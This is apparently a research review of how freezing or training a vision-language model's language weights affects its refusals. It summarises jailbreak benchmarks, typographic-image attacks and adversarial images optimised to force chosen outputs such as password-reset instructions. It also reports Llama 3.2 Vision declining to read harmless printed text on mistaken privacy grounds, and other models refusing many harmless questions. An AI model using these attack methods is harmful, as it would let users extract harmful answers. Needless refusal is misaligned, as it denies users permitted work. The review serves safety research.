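With the photographs, the trained model gave harmful answers 20 percentage points more often than the frozen model. Forgetting that is measurable on text alone accounts for at most 6 of those points. Adding the photographs raised the rate of harmful answers by 35.2 points in the trained model and 20.7 in the frozen one, a difference of 14.5 points with a margin of error of about 5.

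The extra loss appears with any image. A blank picture raised the trained model's rate by 25 points and the frozen model's by 6. Replacing it with a harmful photograph added another 10 points for the trained model and 15 for the frozen one. A blank picture had a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B as on MiniGPT-v2, with a rise of 28 points in the HADES experiments and 27.5 in PolyJailbreak. Training the language weights on images may therefore teach a model to answer whenever an image is present, a kind of forgetting that a text-only test would miss.

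Li and colleagues conclude that a model loses more of its safety when developers train more of its parameters. But the two MiniGPT models differ in other ways. MiniGPT-v2 has no Q-Former, gives its backbone many more image vectors, and learned from a much wider range of tasks. MiniGPT-4 learned mainly to describe pictures, so it may have produced descriptions where MiniGPT-v2 followed the request. Even the text-only rates don't measure forgetting alone, since the frozen MiniGPT-4 also had a higher rate than its backbone.

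LLaVA-1.5 allows a closer comparison, but only between two ways of training the language weights. With harmful photographs, the fully trained version gave harmful answers to 68.1% of the HADES requests and the version with low-rank additions to 62.8%, a difference barely larger than its margin of error. On plain AdvBench text, Zong and colleagues found the reverse, with 6.5% for full training and 10.6% for low-rank additions. That gap nearly vanished once they removed the flagged examples, which suggests that a few harmful examples affect low-rank training more. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that training more parameters makes a model less safe.

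Yang and colleagues also ran the HADES requests on MiniGPT-4, whose language weights are frozen, and LLaVA, whose are trained. With harmful photographs, the unsafe rate was 55.7% for MiniGPT-4 and 68.3% for LLaVA. With optimised images, both rates were about 59%. The models also differ in their connectors and training data.

PolyJailbreak's comparison is even less controlled. Wang and colleagues use LLaVA-1.5 to represent trained backbones and Llama 3.2 Vision to represent frozen ones. The two also differ in their language models, connectors and safety training, any of which could explain a difference in their failure rates.

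When the harmful request is inside the picture, freezing has no visible advantage. In the 50-question FigStep test, the attack succeeded on 90% of questions with the frozen MiniGPT-4 and 92% with LLaVA-1.5. The best guess is that freezing helps somewhat when harmful text comes with a picture, because the backbone's refusals of text still partly apply. When the text is harmless, those refusals may offer little protection for freezing to preserve. Both conclusions rest on a few poorly matched models.

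### The missing experiment

The first stage of LLaVA's training changes only the connector, and the second also changes the language backbone. Comparing the model after each stage would seem to show the effect of training the language weights, but Yang and colleagues tested safety only after the second stage, because they considered that stage essential for meaningful replies.

The first-stage model would be a poor model to test for safety. It has learned only from captions, so it may fail to follow a harmful request for the same reason it fails to follow a harmless one. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that training on 10% to 20% of LLaVA-1.5's caption data gives the finished model most of the benefit of the full set. The researchers take this to mean that the first stage only places image vectors in a region the language model can work with, and that finer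 adaptation happens later. Comparing the two stages would therefore mix the effect of training the language weights with the effect of learning to answer questions.

A fair comparison requires training the frozen version on the question-and-answer data too, while still updating only the connector. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) did this with three-dimensional objects instead of images. They trained two versions of each of three language backbones on the same data, one with only the connector trained and one with low-rank additions to the backbone trained as well. Each version was trained for 16 hours on one graphics processor. The frozen versions generally recognised objects at least as well, so freezing the backbone need not make a model incompetent. The study didn't measure refusals.

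The same design would work for safety. Researchers could start with Llama-2-Chat-7B, which would allow comparison with Lee and colleagues' results, and with a newer chat model that reliably refuses harmful text. They would train two versions of each, one with the backbone frozen and one with all the language weights trained, using the same encoder, connector design and filtered data. Each version needs several training runs, because small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

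Iskandar and colleagues gave the frozen and unfrozen versions equal training time, so the frozen one saw about twice as many examples. A safety test would be better if it gave both versions the same number of examples and compared checkpoints that score equally on harmless image tasks, because otherwise the more competent version could look less safe.

Both versions would then receive the same harmful requests as plain text, as text with a blank image, as text with an unrelated photograph, and as typographic images. Harmless requests in the same formats would show how well each version handles each format. The judge should sort answers into refusals, harmful answers and failures to follow the instruction, as *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) does. If the frozen version gave fewer harmful answers only on plain text, freezing would protect only text-only behaviour. If it also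 gave fewer on typographic images, freezing would protect more than the present evidence suggests.

Attaching the connector from the fully trained version to the original, unmodified backbone could also show why the versions differ. When Iskandar and colleagues made this swap, performance generally fell, but much of the ability to recognise objects remained. If the combination refused as often as the frozen version in a safety test, the trained language weights would be responsible for the fully trained version's extra failures. If it failed as often as the fully trained version, the connector would be the more likely cause.

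The whole experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field. Lee and colleagues needed about six hours on four graphics processors to train each vision-language model, and about a minute to run the safety tests.

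## Flamingo-style models and Llama 3.2 Vision

A developer who freezes the language backbone can still try to teach a vision-language model to refuse harmful images by training the parts that process them. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had no such refusal training, so their failures can't show whether it works.

In models that follow Flamingo's design, the connector consists mainly of new cross-attention layers inside the language backbone. In a large model, these layers can hold billions of weights. Meta used this design for Llama 3.2 Vision, released in September 2024 in versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters. It froze a language model that already had extensive safety training, and included safety data when it trained the combined model on images.

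### Flamingo and OpenFlamingo

DeepMind built the original Flamingo on Chinchilla, a language model trained to predict text but not to refuse requests, so Flamingo had little refusal behaviour to lose. Alayrac and colleagues write that Flamingo behaves like its language model when it gets no image, so it carries the same risks of offensive language, stereotypes and leaks of private information.

The Flamingo researchers' own safety tests with images were brief. They had the model caption photographs of everyday scenes and ran the captions through the Perspective API classifier, which flagged some of them. The researchers read the flagged captions and found nothing clearly toxic. They did not test explicit pictures or toxic prompts, and they warn that these might produce toxic text.

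The researchers also checked whether caption quality differed by gender or skin tone, scoring captions by how closely they matched ones written by humans. None of the four differences they measured was statistically significant. The largest was between captions for people with darker skin, which scored 0.955, and those for people with lighter skin, which scored 0.864. A gap that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers add that a larger sample might still reveal a real difference.

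Flamingo's scores on hateful memes are more relevant to whether the added parts can learn about harm. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP did little better on this test than guessing, which scores 50%. The largest Flamingo scored 46.4% with no example memes in its prompt and 70.0% with 32. The researchers then trained the model on the task, updating the image encoder and the added layers but not the language weights, and the score rose to 86.6%, a record at the time. So the added parts can learn to recognise harmful pictures and get a frozen backbone to label them correctly. However, the prompt included the words written on each meme, and answering a yes-or-no question about hatefulness is much easier than refusing an unexpected request.

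Attackers can also exploit the added layers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo built on MPT-7B, another text predictor. They considered attacks on honest users who upload a picture that someone else has tampered with. They optimised images to make the model produce a chosen caption, such as an instruction to reset one's password. This worked on 52% of photographs with pixel changes too small to see, and on all of them with changes four times as large, which are still hard to notice. A longer caption with a false claim about vaccination worked on 4% of photographs with the smaller changes and 84% with the larger ones.

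The researchers also tried simply to make the captions worse. The larger changes cut the caption quality score from 84.0 to 1.7, below the score of about 3.0 for human captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs.

An image can therefore control a frozen backbone's output very closely through cross-attention. Bailey and colleagues had found the same for models that put image vectors into the text sequence. Neither experiment on OpenFlamingo involved a refusal, and MPT-7B had few refusals to overcome.

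### How Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta placed a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model and trained these layers together with the image encoder. Meta kept training the encoder because this improved performance, especially at reading text in images. The table combines the paper's account with the computing time from Meta's model card for the release.

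| Stage | Frozen language weights | Training data | Processor hours, 11B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base model | About 6 billion image-text pairs | 147,000 |
| Annealing | Base model | About 500 million images at higher resolution | 98,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned model | Conversations and questions about images | 896 |
| Preference training | Instruction-tuned model | Pairs of better and worse answers | 224 |

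Between the second and third stages, Meta replaced the base model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned model, which had been through safety training. Meta therefore used over 99% of the computing time to train the connector with a language model that had little tendency to refuse. MiniGPT-4's connector, by contrast, was trained with a chat model from the start.

This affects the argument that a connector may learn to act like a prompt that discourages refusals. During pretraining, Llama's connector had few refusals to discourage. In the last two stages, it could equally have learned to discourage refusals or to encourage them.

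The connector is also far larger than MiniGPT-4's single linear layer. About 8 billion of the 11B model's 10.6 billion parameters are in the language model. The other 2.6 billion or so, roughly a quarter of the total, are in the cross-attention layers and the image encoder.

The paper's discussion of image safety is mostly about filtering. Meta removed sexual and violent images from the training data and blurred faces. Meta expects this to make the model safer, though the filtering may also leave the connector less trained to recognise violent content. The paper lists no refusals among the image fine-tuning data.

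Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), adds that the developers included "safety mitigation data" in the later stages, but doesn't give the amount or examples. According to the model card, the safety data contained adversarial and borderline prompts, and Meta tried to limit refusals of harmless requests. Meta also took special measures to stop the models from identifying people in pictures.

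The paper appeared two months before the release and describes models still under development, so some details may have changed. On a test of scientific diagrams, for example, the paper's 8B vision model scored 84.4% and the released 11B model scored 91.1%.

### Whether the language weights match Llama 3.1

Meta states that it "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" and calls the vision models drop-in replacements for Llama 3.1. If the parameters are unchanged, the 11B model contains Llama 3.1 8B and the 90B model contains Llama 3.1 70B.

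The published scores are consistent with this. On the four text tests in the model card, the 11B model's scores exactly match those of Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier paper (73.0 for general knowledge, 51.9 for mathematics, 32.8 for science and 68.9 for multilingual problems). The 90B model's scores also exactly match those of the 70B model. Meta may have copied the numbers instead of running the tests again, so the match is only indirect evidence.

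A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, extracted the text part of the 11B instruction-tuned model and loaded it into the structure of Llama 3.1 8B. The user describes the extracted model as identical to Llama 3.1 8B apart from eight extra entries in the embedding table. The published code confirms that every layer has a counterpart with the same name, but that would also be true if the weights had been retrained. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would show within minutes whether they are the same.

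In Flamingo's formula, the feed-forward half of each added block could alter text processing even without an image. According to the extraction code, Llama's added layers take effect only when there is an image, which is why the user could delete them. On plain text, the 11B model should therefore compute the same thing as Llama 3.1 8B if both get the same input. The inputs need checking because the 11B model's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt.

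### How added layers could learn to refuse

Meta's preference training used direct preference optimisation. For each image and question, the training data contains a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. Training minimises this loss:

L(φ) = − log σ( β [ log( p(a⁺) / p₀(a⁺) ) − log( p(a⁻) / p₀(a⁻) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the current model gives an answer, p₀ is the same probability under a reference copy of the model, β sets how strongly the preferences count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights φ belong only to the vision side.

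Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal, the rejected answer is harmful, and β = 1. Before training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the refusal's probability and halves the harmful answer's, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Because the language weights are frozen, the vision side has to produce the whole change by altering the vectors that pass through the frozen layers. The inserted layers can therefore strengthen the backbone's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it.

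*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of ten other models, suggests that this is feasible. It looked for individual neurons that cause refusals by setting one neuron at a time to its average value on harmless requests and checking whether the model became less likely to refuse a harmful one. In each model, it found between 48 and 130 such neurons for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total.

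Switching off all of a model's text neurons lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find those neurons. It was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusals across every kind of image. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no systematic effect.

Even when an image is present, these models seem to rely mainly on what they learned from text to refuse requests. A frozen backbone with good safety training can already refuse, so the added layers would only have to trigger that behavior.

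Recognising when to trigger it may be harder. The researchers could capture the difference between harmful and harmless text with about five directions in the hidden states, but needed at least 50 for pictures, so the added layers may have to learn many separate kinds of visual harm. None of the ten models has Flamingo's design, so this might not hold for Llama 3.2 Vision.

### Typographic images and needless refusals

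Two studies from 2025 tested Llama 3.2 Vision with harmful requests in images, and their results seem to disagree. Ren and colleagues found that it complied with only 4% of harmful requests across four test sets, compared with 48% for LLaVA-1.5 and 59% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose language weights were not kept frozen during vision training. They don't give the size of the Llama model, but they mention 4,096-dimensional vectors, which fits the 11B version. Most of its harmless answers were not refusals.

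| Test | Refused | Partly refused | Did not follow the request | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench with altered images | 42% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| FigStep | 10% | 2% | 84% | 4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 6% | 5% | 86% | 3% |
| SIUO | 5% | 3% | 89% | 3% |

Ren and colleagues attribute many of the failures to follow requests to a misplaced concern about privacy. When they showed the model a picture of printed words, with no person in it, and asked what the text was, it consistently declined on the grounds that it couldn't provide personal identity. It declined even when they made the question multiple choice.

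The rate of harmful answers is therefore low partly because the model avoids reading pictures. Among the FigStep answers that engaged with the request, the model complied in 4 of every 16, or 25%, compared with 49% for LLaVA-1.5 and 60% for Qwen2.5-VL. Llama still looks safer, but the few requests it engaged with may not be typical of the rest.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measured how often models refused under five published attacks. Visual Role-Play prompts the model to act as a character shown in the picture. The last two attacks in the table use optimised images.

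| Attack | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 29.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 99.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 76.0% | 83.0% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| Visual Role-Play | 2.5% | 77.5% | 7.0% | 89.0% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | 98.5% | 98.0% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Visual Adversarial Examples | 99.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |

By this measure the 11B model looks poor on FigStep, since it failed to refuse about 70% of the requests. Ren and colleagues also found few refusals on FigStep, but almost none of the remaining answers were harmful. The two studies can both be right if the model usually replies with something useless.

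That doesn't explain the gap on MM-SafetyBench, where one study found 76% refusals and the other found 11%, even counting partial refusals. One study may have counted the replies about personal identity as refusals, and the other as failures to follow the request. The studies may also have used different prompts.

The 90B model refused 8.5 percentage points more often than the 11B model on FigStep. The percentages suggest about 200 requests per attack, so that difference could be chance, but the difference on Visual Role-Play is far too large to be. Meta used the same general recipe for both models, but the 90B version has a stronger language model, a larger connector and several times as much training, and any of these could be responsible.

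Neither set of results includes the same requests as plain text, so neither shows how much putting the requests in images reduced refusals. The results do show that freezing the language weights and adding safety data did not make the models reliably refuse requests in typographic images.

Newer models, none of them built like Flamingo, do better on a similar test. In the safety-neuron study, ten models received pictures containing a written harmful request, along with a neutral instruction to explain the activity in the picture. They refused between 62% and 100% of the time. With ordinary harmful pictures instead of written requests, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%.

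These models also refuse needlessly. The ten models refused 11% to 60% of harmless questions when the picture contained an unrelated, harmful written request, but at most 6% when there was no picture. Llama's refusal to read ordinary printed words is harder to defend than refusals prompted by a harmful picture, since one could argue that a model should react to such a picture whatever the question.

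### Optimised images

*FORCE* (2025) tested whether images optimised on one model also work on others, using a set of openly malicious requests. For comparison, the researchers added a string of text optimised on a separate language model, Mistral-7B. The table gives three of the paper's five models.

| Target model | Language weights | Optimised text | Standard optimised image | FORCE image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
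| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | Frozen | 53% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Frozen, according to Meta | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained | 5% | 5% | 11% |

Freezing the backbone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is to these images, since the most and least vulnerable models both have frozen backbones. The two models differ in nearly everything else. Vicuna had little safety training, Llama 3.1 had a lot, and their connectors work differently. An image designed to exploit one kind of connector may have no effect on another. The table also doesn't show how often the models complied with the requests without an attack, and Vicuna might have complied with many of them anyway.

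The 13% for optimised text probably reflects a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B. If the researchers left out the image, the added layers did not affect those answers.

Llama 3.2 Vision might still fail against an image made for it, as every model did in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) optimised a separate image against each of several models. The results list one of these only as "Llama", presumably Llama 3.2 Vision, since Meta's earlier Llama models don't accept images. The optimised images succeeded more often than the comparison methods, which included a text-only attack. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so an image optimised against the model itself is the more realistic threat.

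### The same dilemma as text, caption and picture

The clearest comparison between text and images for the 90B model concerns moral choices rather than refusals. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The number saved ranged from a tenth of the number sacrificed to ten times that number.

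Each dilemma came in three forms: a short text, a picture, and the model's own caption of the picture. The picture showed the scene in the style of a video game with the dilemma written on it, and the caption included any words the model read in the picture.

Given text, the 90B model chose to act about 10% of the time when the sacrifice was ten times the benefit, and about 60% of the time when the benefit was ten times the sacrifice. Given the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. In most of the models, captions gave much the same results as text.

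The models probably didn't fail because they misread the text, since the researchers checked that every model could transcribe the text in the images with over 95% similarity. The caption results also suggest that extra detail about the scene wasn't the problem. If Meta's account of the weights is right, the same frozen language model produced all of these choices, and it stopped responding to the numbers only when the image came in through the cross-attention layers.

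This resembles FigStep, where models can read a harmful request in a picture but often don't refuse it as they would in text. The comparison is imperfect because safety data for images would not normally teach a model to count lives. The effect also occurs in models without frozen backbones. LLaVA-1.6-34B acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with pictures, again regardless of the number of lives.

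### What the added layers learned

If Llama 3.2 Vision reliably refused harmful requests in pictures and still read harmless pictures normally, that would be good evidence that training the added cross-attention layers and image encoder can make a model safer. The language model's refusals might extend to pictures on their own, but the FigStep results for MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat suggest that they often don't, so the extra safety would most likely come from the added parts.

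Poor results are harder to interpret. Meta may have used too little safety data, or data that doesn't match the test, such as examples about identifying people when the test uses printed instructions. The added layers might be unable to trigger refusals reliably. The encoder might miss the harmful content, or the rest of the fine-tuning data might have made the layers more likely to answer than refuse. The published results don't show which of these causes is responsible.

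The misplaced refusals about identity are the best sign that the added vision parts learned something about safety. Meta says it worked to stop the models from identifying people in pictures, and the model then refused to read pictures with no people in them. Llama 3.1 may have learned from text to protect personal information, but only the vision parts could have made a picture of ordinary words trigger that response. They seem to have learned to refuse too broadly, and with better data they could presumably learn to refuse the right things.

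A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on the same requests would help, but the results above don't include that model.

Meta published the 11B model both before and after fine-tuning, which also makes a more informative experiment possible. Researchers could attach the cross-attention layers and encoder from the earlier version to the instruction-tuned language weights, roughly recreating the model as it stood just after Meta swapped the language weights. Any difference between this hybrid and the finished model would have to come from the last two stages of training, because the language weights would be the same. The hybrid would probably be worse at following instructions about pictures, so the test would need matching harmless requests as a control.

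### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta released Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, a separate classifier, alongside the vision models. It can check a user's text and image before they reach the main model, and check the answer before the user sees it. Meta advises developers not to deploy Llama 3.2 on its own and includes such filters by default in its demonstration software.

A filter of this kind avoids the main difficulty with a frozen backbone, because its developers can train it directly on harmful pictures without risking the main model's abilities. But it only protects users of products that include it, since someone who downloads the model to misuse it can leave the filter out.

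The filter also makes Meta's own safety evidence harder to interpret. The model card describes adversarial tests of Llama models running together with Meta's filters. Good results on such tests wouldn't show how much the added layers had learned, because the filter might have caught requests that the model would have answered. Meta did evaluate one danger specific to images, that image input might increase the models' scientific capabilities relevant to chemical, biological and similar weapons. It concluded that an increase over Llama 3.1 was unlikely.

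### Which current models keep a frozen backbone

Llama 3.2 Vision is more than two years old. Most current vision-language models train the language weights. The clearest recent exception is the model that Lee, O'Neill and colleagues built on GLM-5.2.

A model described as "adapted" doesn't necessarily have a frozen backbone. The safety-neuron study applies the term to Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, meaning that their developers joined an image encoder to an existing language model, but neither model has a frozen backbone. The study calls Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 "natively multimodal". Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 to check whether their backbones were frozen.

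Developers still commonly freeze the language weights when they adapt a released model to their own purposes. According to PyTorch's *llama3_2_vision_11b* page, which documents a widely used fine-tuning library, the default settings for the 11B model keep the language weights fixed and train the image encoder and the cross-attention layers. A company that used these settings to fine-tune the model on its own invoices or medical scans would leave Llama's text refusals as they were, but it would change the parts that hold any safety training for images. Testing the fine-tuned model with harmful text alone would not reveal any damage to that training.
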